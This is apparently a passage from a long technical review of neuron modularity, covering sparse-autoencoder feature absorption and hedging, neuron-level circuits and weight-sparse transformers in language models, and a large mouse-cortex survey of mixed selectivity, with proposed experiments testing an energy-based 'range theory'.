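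It is hard to prove that such a neuron encodes only one variable. The French neuron also fires on French names in other languages. Another neuron identified the titles of scientific papers with a score above 0.95 out of 1, but titles accounted for less than half of its activity and section headings for the rest. A neuron's strongest responses can also make it look more selective than it is. For one heavily mixed neuron, 16 of the 20 strongest responses in 10 billion tokens were to the same fragment of German words beginning with "Schönhe".

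As models grow, some features gain a dedicated neuron, while others split into more specific features. For example, a large model could have separate neurons for abbreviations and for shouting instead of one for capital letters.

*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) measured how many neurons recur across GPT-2 models trained from different random initial weights. Only about 1–5% did, and these were often interpretable. The paper presents this as evidence that single neurons are the wrong unit of analysis for most behaviour. But a neuron that encodes a single variable might have no counterpart in another model, so the figure does not measure how many neurons encode single variables.

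### Sparse autoencoders

When neurons in a layer mix variables, researchers can search for the direction in the layer's activity space that represents each variable. Their main tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that they train on the layer's recorded activity.

1. The encoder turns the layer's activity into a longer list of numbers, f = ReLU(W_enc(a − b_dec) + b_enc). Each entry of f is the activity of one unit, called a latent.
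2. The decoder reconstructs the original activity as â = W_dec f + b_dec. Each latent therefore adds its own direction, a column of W_dec, in proportion to its activity.
3. Training minimises |a − â|² + λΣᵢfᵢ. The first term penalises reconstruction errors. The second penalises total activity, so the autoencoder learns to explain each input with few latents.

Suppose two neurons store three variables in directions 120 degrees apart. An autoencoder with three latents can use these directions as both its encoder and decoder weights, with no bias terms.

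| Active variable | Neurons | Latents before ReLU | Latents after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1, 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Second | −0.5, 0.87 | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 1, 0 |
| Third | −0.5, −0.87 | −0.5, −0.5, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| First and second | 0.5, 0.87 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |

Both neurons respond to several variables, but each latent responds to one. In the last row, the active variables are recovered at half strength, so the method works best when few variables are active together. Researchers interpret a latent as they would a neuron, by examining the texts that activate it.

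### When one variable implies another

Sparse autoencoders can mix variables too. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) describe one form of this mixing, which they call feature absorption. It can occur when one variable is active only if another is. For example, the word "short" starts with S, so an autoencoder with one latent per variable must activate both the "short" latent and the "starts with S" latent on that word. The autoencoder can reduce its activity if the "short" latent adds both directions and the "starts with S" latent stays inactive on "short".

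The same effect appeared in a toy model with four variables and four latents. When the variables were independent, the autoencoder recovered all four. In a second version, one variable, the child, was active in 5% of inputs and only together with a parent variable that was active in 25%. The parent's latent then stopped firing whenever the child was active, and the child's latent took over the parent's direction.

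If all directions have length 1, separate latents have an average total activity of 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30. With absorption, the parent's latent fires in 20% of inputs and the child's latent fires at √2 in 5%, so the total is 0.20 + 0.05√2 ≈ 0.27. Both versions reconstruct the input perfectly.

The range theory also favours mixing here. The child never occurs without the parent, so one corner is missing, and a neuron with activity

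z = parent − child

never goes negative. Its average squared activity is 0.20, compared with 0.30 for two separate neurons with weights of the same size. This neuron fires exactly when the parent's latent does under absorption. The two accounts use different penalties, but in both, the missing combination makes the mixture cheaper.

Chanin and colleagues found the same pattern in autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B, a language model from Google. One latent identified words starting with S fairly well (a score of 0.81 out of 1) but did not fire on "short", where a latent for that word fired instead. The second latent's direction was about a fifth as aligned with the "starts with S" direction as the first's, but its activity was about five times as high, so it contributed about as much along that direction. Removing the second latent greatly reduced the model's preference for the correct first letter.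 After they took the "starts with S" component out of this latent, removing the rest had no significant effect.

To measure absorption more generally, they trained a classifier to identify each word's first letter from the model's activity. They then counted the words that the classifier got right but for which the letter's own latents were inactive and one other latent represented the letter instead. Absorption occurred in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and was more common in wider and sparser ones. They consider their measure an underestimate because it misses cases where several latents share the absorbed variable.

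Their measure also stops working after layer 17 because by then the model has moved the letter information to a later position in the text. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) describes an alternative that directly measures each latent's contribution to the classifier and so works more reliably across layers.

Latents can miss words even without absorption. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) confirms that absorption grows with width and sparsity. But in ReLU autoencoders with fewer than about 50 active latents per input, a letter's latents fired on only 9–70% of its words, and no other latent absorbed the rest. These autoencoders had no latent that represented the letter.

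*HiPACE* (2026) derives a threshold for a related choice. Suppose k kinds of fruit are active at once, and each differs from the shared "fruit" direction by a component of size α. One latent for fruit loses these components, with a total error of kα². Using k latents keeps them but adds k − 1 further penalties of λ. The costs are equal when

λ = α²k/(k − 1)

For α = 0.5, the threshold is 0.5 with two active kinds and 0.375 with three. Above the threshold, the single latent is better. *HiPACE* also calls this absorption, although here the specific variables lose their latents and the general one keeps its latent.

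### When the autoencoder is too narrow

A different distortion appears when an autoencoder has fewer latents than there are variables. In *Feature Hedging* (2025), Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso trained autoencoders with a single latent on two variables. The next table combines their results with those for autoencoders that had a latent for every variable.

| Relation between variables | Combinations that occur | One latent | One latent per variable |
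|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | All four | One variable | Separate |
| Positively correlated | All four | Mixed, unless the sparsity penalty is high | Separate |
| Negatively correlated | All four | Mixed, with opposite signs | Separate |
| One implies the other | Three | Mixed | Absorption |

A single latent mixes correlated variables because reconstructing both imperfectly gives a smaller squared error than reconstructing one perfectly and ignoring the other. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso call this feature hedging. The last column matches the range theory's prediction that, with enough units, a missing combination of values can cause mixing but correlation alone does not.

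One study measured hedging, in which a latent contains parts of variables that have no latent of their own, in autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. It added 64 latents to a trained autoencoder and continued the training. If the old latents had contained parts of the variables that the new latents represent, they should lose those parts, and their directions should change. The study calculated how far the old latents moved along the new latents' directions and subtracted their movement along random directions. In one example, a new latent represented style sheets in web pages, and the old latent that lost the largest component to it represented the HTML attribute that links to such files.

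Hedging was much stronger in autoencoders with 4,096 latents or fewer. It was still above zero at 65,536, the largest width tested, which suggests even these autoencoders have fewer latents than the model has variables. Changing the width cannot remove both hedging and absorption, because hedging is worse in narrow autoencoders and absorption is worse in wide ones. Chanin and colleagues reduced both problems by training nested groups of latents and adjusting the weight of each group's errors, but eliminated neither.

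### Circuits made of neurons

These distortions have renewed interest in neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared neurons with autoencoder latents in Llama 3.1 8B. The model had to choose the verb form that agrees with a subject, as in "the athlete that the managers like does". The researchers looked for a circuit, a small set of units that accounts for the choice.

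To test a circuit, they fixed all other units at their average activity. Let m be the model's preference for the correct verb form over the incorrect one. The circuit's faithfulness is

(m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(whole model) − m(nothing))

where "nothing" means that every unit is fixed. A perfect circuit scores 1. They also did the reverse, fixing only the circuit's units, after which a score near 0 shows that the circuit left out nothing important.

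A circuit of about 200 MLP neurons came close to perfect on both tests and was about as small as circuits made of autoencoder latents. Earlier studies had measured an MLP's output to the residual stream. Arora and colleagues instead measured each neuron after the nonlinearity, where the neurons' axes are privileged, and this change alone made the circuits about 100 times smaller. The rest of the improvement came from a better method for estimating each neuron's influence.

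They also traced how the model answers questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They selected 23 neurons with meaningful descriptions from 257 influential ones and sorted them into six groups, including one for Texas and one for saying a capital. Changing the activity of five of the six groups changed the model's answer. When they suppressed the Texas group, for example, the model named the capital of another state. Across 50 such questions, changing a single neuron switched most answers from the capital to the state.

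This is strong evidence that single neurons can have a specific effect on behaviour, but the neurons in a small circuit need not be modular. Even if only a few neurons matter for one task, each could encode other variables in other texts. For instance, one neuron in the group for saying "Austin" has the description "words ending in 'un'". The researchers also chose the 23 neurons by hand, and they acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

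### Training with few connections

Researchers can also change how they train the network. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained language models on Python code at OpenAI while forcing most weights to be zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They also limited activity so that about one unit in four was active.

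Limiting the number of nonzero weights directly favours modular neurons. In the photograph example, the modular code needs two nonzero weights to encode the animal and the ground and two to read them out, while the mixed code needs four for each step. A linear code for two variables needs at least two for each step, so the modular code has this advantage whichever combinations of animal and ground occur.

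Gao and colleagues compared the models on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same type of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they removed as many units as possible while keeping the loss below a target. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller in sparse models than in ordinary models with the same overall loss. The complete quotation-mark circuit had 12 units and 9 connections. One unit detected quotation marks, and another was positive for double quotes and negative for single ones.

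Some units in these circuits encoded a single variable across the full range of training text, but others did not. In more complex tasks, variables were spread over several units that also had other functions, though much less than in ordinary models. Gao and colleagues suggest that a little superposition may be useful, or that their models were too narrow. Widening the models while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same improved both performance and interpretability, which fits the second explanation.

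*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extends the finding to connections. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained one at a time, a far larger share than in ordinary models.

The main objection to this method is that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues do not expect it to reach the most capable models. Their results show that training can make neurons a better unit of analysis, but not that neurons are already a good unit in the models people use. They found that one sparse circuit loses track of nested brackets in long lists. The same weakness appeared in ordinary models, so the two kinds of model may share some mechanisms.

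### Do the theories' conditions hold?

The range theory assumes nonnegative activity, a cost on activity and more neurons than variables. Large networks meet these conditions only in part.

| Condition | Ordinary models | Sparse autoencoders | Weight-sparse models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonnegative activity | With ReLU; only nearly or not at all with newer nonlinearities | Yes | Nearly, in MLP neurons |
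| Cost or limit on activity | Usually none | Yes | Yes |
| Limit on weights | Usually a penalty on their size | Often a fixed length for each direction | A limit on their number |
| More units than variables | Probably not | Probably not | Probably not |

Pythia's neurons use a smooth version of the ReLU called GELU, whose output never falls below about −0.17. In Llama 3.1, each MLP neuron multiplies the output of a similar function by a second signal, so its activity can be strongly positive or strongly negative. The argument about offsets does not apply to these neurons.

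The missing activity penalty matters more, because without it training does not favour a small offset in a mixed neuron. Weight decay, which penalises squared weights, cannot replace this penalty in the linear theory, because a rotation leaves the sum of the squared weights unchanged.

The theory therefore makes no direct prediction for most large models. The mixed neurons in their early layers fit the shortage account better. That account also predicts that important variables keep their own neurons, and the neurons for French and for Go fit this prediction. Gurnee and colleagues propose this explanation, but they did not vary how important a variable was.

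### What a direct test would measure

None of these studies removed a combination of values from the training data of a vision or language model, so none tests range independence directly. A test could vary two properties of documents, such as language (English or French) and type (legal or other). One model would train on all four combinations in equal numbers, a second on correlated data in which French legal documents were rare, and a third on data with the same correlation but no French legal documents.

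The researchers would then score the neurons' modularity with CInfoM, which allows for correlated variables. They would use only the three combinations that every model had seen, because an unfamiliar kind of document could itself change the neurons' activity. They would run the experiment with and without a penalty on squared activity, and with layers of different widths.

| Change | Range theory | Shortage of neurons |
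|---|---|---|
| Stronger correlation, all combinations present | Mostly modular | Depends on how often the variables are active together |
| French legal documents removed | More mixing, if activity has a cost | No special effect of the last few documents |
| Wider layers | No change once there are enough neurons | Less mixing |

The hardest part would be removing every French legal document from the training data. An automatic filter would probably miss some among billions of words, and even one counts under the exact theorem. A trained network might ignore so few examples, so the experiment would have to test several small proportions as well as zero. Removing these documents would also remove other combinations, such as French text with the names of courts, and a neuron might mix variables because those are missing. Computer-generated images would avoid both problems, because the experimenter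 controls every variable, but the result might not hold for natural data.

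## How common single-variable neurons are in the cortex

Neuroscientists have disagreed for decades about how many cortical neurons encode a single variable. At a 2023 conference session described in The Transmitter, some researchers cited cells tuned to movement direction, confidence or reward, and others replied that such cells are exceptions. One reason for the disagreement is that laboratories recorded different areas, in different animals, during different tasks, which makes their results hard to compare. Posani and colleagues addressed this problem by analysing many areas of the mouse cortex during a single task.

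They posted their results as a preprint in November 2024. *Nature* published the final paper on 15 July 2026 as *Rarely categorical, highly separable representations along the cortical hierarchy*, according to SciTechDaily's *A Massive Study Reveals the Brain Is Far More Flexible*. The detailed numbers below come from the preprint, which had not been peer reviewed.

### One task and 43 regions

The recordings come from the International Brain Laboratory, a consortium whose members train mice on the same task. A striped pattern appears on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse earns water by turning a wheel to bring it to the centre. The pattern's contrast varies from 0 to 100%. After the first 90 trials, the session alternates between blocks in which 80% of the patterns appear on the left and blocks in which 80% appear on the right, so a mouse can use the block to guess the side when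 the pattern is faint.

Posani and colleagues used 153 sessions and 13,733 neurons from 43 cortical regions. They described each trial by eight variables: block, stimulus side, contrast, choice, outcome, wheel speed, whisker movement and licking. For each neuron, they fitted the equation

y(t) = Σᵥ βᵥ(t) xᵥ(t)

Here y is the neuron's activity relative to its average at time t, xᵥ is the value of variable v, and βᵥ is the strength of the neuron's response to it. With 100 time steps per trial, each neuron would need 800 coefficients. The researchers reduced this to 40 by building every βᵥ(t) from the same five patterns over time, a method called reduced-rank regression. They then summed each βᵥ(t) over the trial, which gave every neuron a profile of eight numbers.

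On held-out trials, the equation explained an average of 16% of the variance in activity. Much of the rest is noise, but some may reflect unmeasured variables. The researchers kept only neurons for which the eight variables clearly improved the prediction, so the results describe neurons that the task affects.

### Testing for clusters

Each neuron's profile is a point in a space with eight axes. If a region contains distinct types of neuron, its points should form separate groups. The researchers sorted the points into between 3 and 20 groups and scored each grouping by the average of

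(b − a)/max(a, b)

where a is a neuron's average distance to the others in its group and b is its average distance to the nearest other group. A neuron that is 1 unit from its own group and 2 from the next scores 0.5.

A high score does not prove that groups exist, because cutting one long cloud of points into pieces can also produce one. The researchers therefore generated 100 artificial populations per region from a single Gaussian (bell-shaped) cloud with the same mean, covariance and number of neurons as the real population. They counted a region as categorical only if its score was significantly higher than those of the artificial populations.

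Of the 20 regions with at least 50 usable neurons, three passed: the primary visual cortex, the primary auditory cortex and the part of the primary somatosensory cortex that serves the upper limb. All three are primary sensory areas, but five other parts of the primary somatosensory cortex, including the areas for the whiskers and the mouth, did not pass. Clustering became weaker from sensory to cognitive regions (correlation −0.63).

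Small samples don't fully explain the negative results. The upper-limb area passed with fewer than 100 neurons, while the mouth area and the primary motor cortex failed with more than 400 each.

Clusters reappeared when the researchers pooled neurons from several regions that individually had none. Groups of somatomotor and medial regions were clearly categorical, but the prefrontal and lateral groups were not. (A heading in the preprint lists the lateral group instead of the medial one, but medial is correct according to the text and the scores.) The cortex as a whole was also categorical. Posani and colleagues write in the abstract of a revised version that the structure of the code depends on scale. In the Zuckerman Institute's account, Lorenzo Posani compares this to a map of voters, which shows clear regional blocs but a mix of opinions within each neighbourhood.

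### What the test says about single neurons

The three categorical regions are not modular. In the primary visual cortex, the best grouping had five clusters. Two mainly reflected the block, two mainly reflected whisker movement, and the fifth combined stimulus side, contrast and choice. In the auditory cortex, the clusters depended most on reward and whisker movement. Posani and colleagues suggest that primary areas get their clusters from separate input streams, which later areas mix.

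The lack of clusters elsewhere is better evidence about modularity. If every neuron strongly encoded one of the eight variables, the points would lie along the eight axes and should form groups. A region without clusters is therefore unlikely to be fully modular for these variables. It could still contain many modular neurons, because the score is averaged over the region. For example, 20 modular neurons among 200 mixed ones might barely change it. The preprint does not report how many neurons responded to only one variable.

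The regression can also make a modular neuron look mixed. It penalises the squares of the coefficients, which favours splitting the weight between correlated variables. Trained mice usually choose correctly, so side and choice are strongly correlated. Suppose their correlation were 0.9 and a neuron followed only the choice, with a true coefficient of 1. With a penalty equal to a tenth of each variable's variance, the regression would assign 0.73 to choice and 0.23 to side. The penalty in the survey may have been weaker, but the error is always in the same direction when variables are positively correlated.

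A positive result shows that the points are more clustered than a Gaussian cloud. A continuous cloud with an unusual shape could also produce this result, so it doesn't prove that a region has discrete types. Researchers could use the same public recordings to estimate the number of single-variable neurons, but they would have to test each neuron separately by checking whether a second variable improves the prediction of its activity on held-out trials.

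### How many dimensions each region uses

The survey also measured the geometry of each population's activity across 16 conditions, which combined two values each of stimulus side, contrast, block and whisker movement. The analysis could not include choice because mice rarely turned the wheel the wrong way when the stimulus appeared on the side the block favoured.

They first measured how evenly the differences between conditions were spread over directions in activity space. If λᵢ is the variance along direction i, the participation ratio is

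(Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

The ratio equals 1 if all the variance lies along one direction and 4 if the variance is divided equally among four directions. It rose from sensory to cognitive regions (correlation 0.75) and was lower in regions with stronger clustering (correlation −0.75).

A simple model explains the link. If neurons form k randomly placed clusters and the population distinguishes M conditions, the highest ratio to expect is

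M k(1 + σ²)² / (1 + M + k(1 + σ²)²)

where σ is the spread within clusters relative to the spread between them. For 16 conditions and four clusters of identical neurons, this comes to 3.0, because each cluster acts like one large neuron. If the spread within clusters is as large as the spread between them (σ = 1), it rises to 7.8. Varied neurons can thus give a population many dimensions even when it has only a few clusters. Across regions, the predicted and measured ratios were closely related (slope 1.03, with a standard error of 0.28).

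Shattering dimensionality is the share of possible ways to divide the conditions into two groups that a linear readout can carry out. To measure it, the researchers first merged conditions that a readout could not tell apart, which left 5 conditions in the somatosensory area for the nose and all 16 in the secondary motor cortex. They then tested 200 random divisions into equal halves. In almost every region, a readout succeeded on about 90% or more of them.

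This is weaker evidence for nonlinear mixing than it may seem, because the survey counted a division as successful if the readout was right about two thirds of the time. With one noiseless modular neuron per variable, a linear readout can separate only 52 of the 6,435 equal divisions of 16 conditions without error (less than 1%), but it can reach two-thirds accuracy on far more. For example, no linear readout of modular neurons can perfectly separate conditions with an odd number of variables at their higher value from those with an even number. But a readout that classifies a condition as odd when at least three variables are high is still right for 11 of the 16 conditions, or 69%.

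The high scores therefore show that each region supports many approximate classifications of the conditions it distinguishes. To show how much of this comes from mixing, the researchers would need to compare the regions with simulated modular populations that have the same noise, as Rigotti and colleagues did for the monkeys that remembered two objects.

### Why clusters might be rare

One explanation Posani and colleagues suggest for the lack of clusters is that modular neurons may save little energy compared with what the brain uses at rest. This would weaken the energy theories even if their mathematics is right, because such a small saving might have little effect on evolution or learning.

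High dimensionality is also easy to produce, because random nonlinear connections already create diverse responses. A brain could therefore start out mixed and stay that way unless learning changed it. Anne Churchland, a neurobiologist at the University of California, Los Angeles, who helped collect the recordings, writes in The Transmitter that a brain with less structure is easier to build, because axons (the fibres that carry a neuron's output) do not need precise targets.

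The task could also be responsible. The mice had practised one fairly simple task, often to excess, and recurrent networks need clusters only when trained on complex tasks. Posani and colleagues therefore think recordings during several tasks might reveal more structure. The abstract of their revised version calls the same task "complex", so it is unclear how far the survey applies to harder tasks. The team is now working with Ueli Rutishauser's group at Caltech to look for similar results in people, according to the Zuckerman Institute.

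The existence of genetically distinct cell types does not show that neurons' responses fall into separate groups, because the responses of different types may blend into each other. A study of gene activity in the mouse visual cortex, which the preprint discusses, found that neurons' responses to changes in the animal's state varied along a continuous genetic axis.

### Evidence for specialised cells

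The main counterexamples in the frontal cortex come from rats. In *Frontal cortex neuron types categorically encode single decision variables* (2019), Hirokawa, Vaughan and colleagues trained rats on a task that combined judging a stimulus with weighing rewards. Neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, which is involved in evaluating outcomes, fell into distinct groups, and each group's responses matched one variable in a model of the rats' choices, such as confidence in the decision. Neurons that project to the striatum, a structure deeper in the brain, encoded overall value.

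Hocker, Brody and colleagues (2021), in *Subpopulations of neurons in lOFC encode previous and current rewards at time of choice*, found five clusters of neurons in the lateral orbitofrontal cortex of rats. All five carried information about the rat's choice and about receiving a reward, and only one also carried information, just before the choice, about previous rewards. The study is better evidence for functional groups of neurons than for single-variable neurons.

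These results conflict less with the survey than they seem to. Posani and colleagues had enough neurons for their clustering test in only one orbitofrontal region, the ventrolateral part, and fewer than 100 there. They have no result for the lateral part, where Hocker's group found clusters. The animals and tasks also differed. The rats had to weigh reward and confidence, whereas the mice mostly had to report where a pattern appeared. The choice of null model is unlikely to explain the difference in results, because Posani and colleagues based their Gaussian comparison on the one Hirokawa's group used.

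Other researchers doubt that value has its own neurons. Benjamin Hayden, a neuroscientist at Baylor College of Medicine, told The Transmitter that in his group's risky-choice task, the brain compared options using a diverse population of neurons rather than a separate cluster dedicated to value.

Evidence for single-variable neurons is stronger in the visual system. *Unsupervised deep learning identifies semantic disentanglement in single inferotemporal face patch neurons* (Higgins, Chang and colleagues, 2021) compared neurons in a face-selective area of the macaque brain with units of β-variational autoencoders trained on pictures of faces. Some of these units varied with a property people can name, such as age or gender. Single neurons matched single units of these models more closely than units of several alternative models, including image classifiers. The researchers could reconstruct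 unfamiliar faces from the activity of a few neurons.

This is good evidence that the neurons' axes are not arbitrary, but a non-arbitrary axis can still mix several variables. The variables also come from the model, and another model might describe the same neuron as a mixture.

A similar comparison by Khosla and colleagues, described earlier, found shared axes in the visual and auditory systems. According to Posani and colleagues, that structure also appeared mainly at the larger scale. Khosla's group did not find it within face-selective and similar regions of the visual cortex, but this result is preliminary and relies on functional MRI, which may be too coarse to detect such structure.

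Concept cells are a striking example of specialized neurons. In *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005) recorded from people with epilepsy who had electrodes implanted for medical reasons. One neuron responded to different photographs of the actress Halle Berry, to a drawing of her and to her written name. Its response depended on her identity and hardly at all on how she was presented.

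These neurons are in the medial temporal lobe, which includes the hippocampus, so they are weak evidence about most of the cortex. It is also hard to show that a neuron responds to only one concept, because researchers can test only a small fraction of the concepts a person knows in one session. Suppose each neuron responds to a random 1 in 200 concepts. If a person sees 100 concepts, 39% of the neurons will respond to at least one, and 77% of those will respond to exactly one. That 77% would seem to encode a single concept, but if the person knows 10,000 concepts, each neuron would respond to about 50.

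### Which neurons the recordings miss

Liam Paninski objects that single electrodes overlook quiet neurons with varied responses, which can make single-variable neurons seem much more common than they are. If 10 of 100 neurons encode one variable, and an electrode picks up half of those 10 but only an eighth of the other 90, 31% of the recorded neurons will be single-variable. If the researchers then discard half of the recorded mixed neurons because they cannot explain them, the share rises to 47%. Stefano Fusi told the Zuckerman Institute that neuroscientists did discard such neurons for decades.

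The survey reduces this bias by using Neuropixels probes, which record many neurons at once. But it has a bias in the opposite direction, because Posani and colleagues excluded neurons that fired less than 0.5 times per second on average. A neuron that fires ten times in one second of every minute and is otherwise silent averages only 0.17 times per second, so the survey would miss it. Very selective neurons often fire this way. The survey could also miss neurons specialised for something the task never varied.

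Neither bias explains why clusters weaken from sensory to cognitive regions, because the researchers recorded and selected neurons the same way in every region. That trend is more reliable than any estimate of how many neurons are specialists.

### Parietal neurons that change roles

The parietal cortex, which combines signals from different senses, is a second example of an area whose neurons don't form distinct categories. In *A category-free neural population supports evolving demands during decision-making*, Raposo, Kaufman and Churchland (2014) recorded from rats that made decisions about sounds and lights. The neurons' responses to the task variables were spread randomly across the population. Activity also varied along different directions while the rats were deciding than while they were moving, so a single population could support both stages. The survey also found no significant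 clusters among the more than 200 usable neurons in the anterior visual area, which overlaps with the mouse's parietal cortex.

A study by Yuma Osako and colleagues at MIT found that the same neurons can hold different variables at different times. *Nature Neuroscience* published the study in August 2026, according to the Bulgarian news site DarikNews. The site reports that mice had to remember a sound, judge whether a second sound matched it, and then plan an action. A group of parietal neurons that took part in remembering the sound later took part in planning the action. MIT's *flexible brain circuits can switch between different tasks* describes the same finding but places the neurons in the prefrontal cortex.

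Osako describes the result as one population of neurons using the same computation to hold different kinds of information in memory. These cells are mixed-selective because their activity depends on both the sound and the planned action. A researcher who recorded only the first part of the trial could mistake them for neurons that encode only sound.

The energy theory may explain this sharing. If the memory of the sound fades before the plan forms, the two signals are never active together, which favours mixing, as with preparing and making a single reach. If the mice had to remember a new sound while planning an action, the theory would predict more separate neurons. The computational account would also predict mixing in this task, because judging whether two sounds match is an exclusive-or problem.

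### Missing combinations in the mouse task

The survey's task also has missing combinations, which may explain some of the mixed neurons in the survey. This explanation is an inference from Theorem 2.1. Neither Posani's group nor Dorrell's proposes it, and no experiment has tested it.

The mouse gets water if its choice matches the stimulus side and no water otherwise, so these two variables fully determine the outcome of a trial. Any two of the three variables can take every combination of values, but only four of the eight combinations of all three occur, as in the earlier example where the third variable is the product of the other two. Energy efficiency alone therefore favours mixing if a population must represent all three variables.

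That example assumed that all four conditions were equally common, but trained mice make few errors. Let s₁ be 1 for a stimulus on the right and −1 for one on the left, let s₂ be the choice in the same terms, and let e be 1 after an error and −1 after a correct response. Consider the neuron

z = s₁ − s₂ + e + 1

It has an activity of 4 when the stimulus is on the right and the mouse chooses left, and is silent on all other trials. The alternative is three modular neurons, s₁ + 1, s₂ + 1 and e + 1, with weights of the same size. The table gives the average squared activity if both sides are equally common and equally difficult.

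| Correct trials | Neuron for one kind of error | Three modular neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| 80% | 1.6 | 4.8 |
| 95% | 0.4 | 4.2 |

The mixed neuron uses less energy at every level of accuracy, so the inequality in Theorem 2.1 fails and the best linear code contains some mixing. The kind of mixing depends on accuracy. A neuron that fires for just one kind of correct trial uses less energy than the three modular neurons only if fewer than two thirds of trials are correct. Well-trained mice are correct more often than that, so the theory favours neurons that respond to a particular kind of error.

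Other variables in the survey may also have missing combinations. A mouse that chooses one direction will rarely turn the wheel at full speed the other way, and errors are rare when the block and the stimulus agree. However, rare combinations still count in the exact theorem.

This argument cannot explain all the mixing. Side, contrast, block and whisker movement occur in all 16 combinations, so under the range theory, a population that represented only these variables should be modular. When Posani and colleagues repeated the clustering test on neurons' average responses to these 16 conditions, clustering again weakened towards cognitive regions (correlation −0.62). This is evidence against the theory, but it isn't decisive, because the researchers reduced the responses to two dimensions before looking for clusters, and four variables in separate neurons need four dimensions. The neurons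 may also represent choice and outcome, and any resulting mixing could hide the groups.

Researchers could run a first test on the existing recordings by checking whether neurons that respond to only one kind of error are more common than neurons that respond to only one kind of correct trial. Mice make few errors when the block and the stimulus agree, so most of the useful trials would be those in which the two disagree. But a positive result would not show that energy was the cause, because a mouse could also use the error-specific neurons to learn from its mistakes.

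A better test would change which combinations of side, choice and outcome occur. One group of mice would do the standard task. For a second group, the experimenters would reverse the outcome on a random 10% of trials, so that some correct choices earned nothing and some errors earned water. All eight combinations would then occur. At 80% accuracy, the mixed neuron would need an offset of 3 instead of 1, and its average squared activity would rise from 1.6 to 7.9. The modular neurons' average squared activity would together be only 5.0, so the energy theory predicts that separate neurons would encode side, choice and outcome in the second group. The computational account does not clearly predict this change, because the mice would still make the same decision from the same stimuli.

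CInfoM, the modularity score that allows for correlated variables, is undefined for the first group because side and choice fully determine the outcome. A regression would still work, since no weighted sum of side and choice equals the outcome. The researchers would need to fit it to the four combinations that both groups experienced and balance their frequencies so that errors counted as much as correct choices. They would also need to test several proportions of reversed outcomes, because an error that earned water would occur on only 2% of trials, and a brain that tolerates small mistakes might not adapt its code to such rare events.
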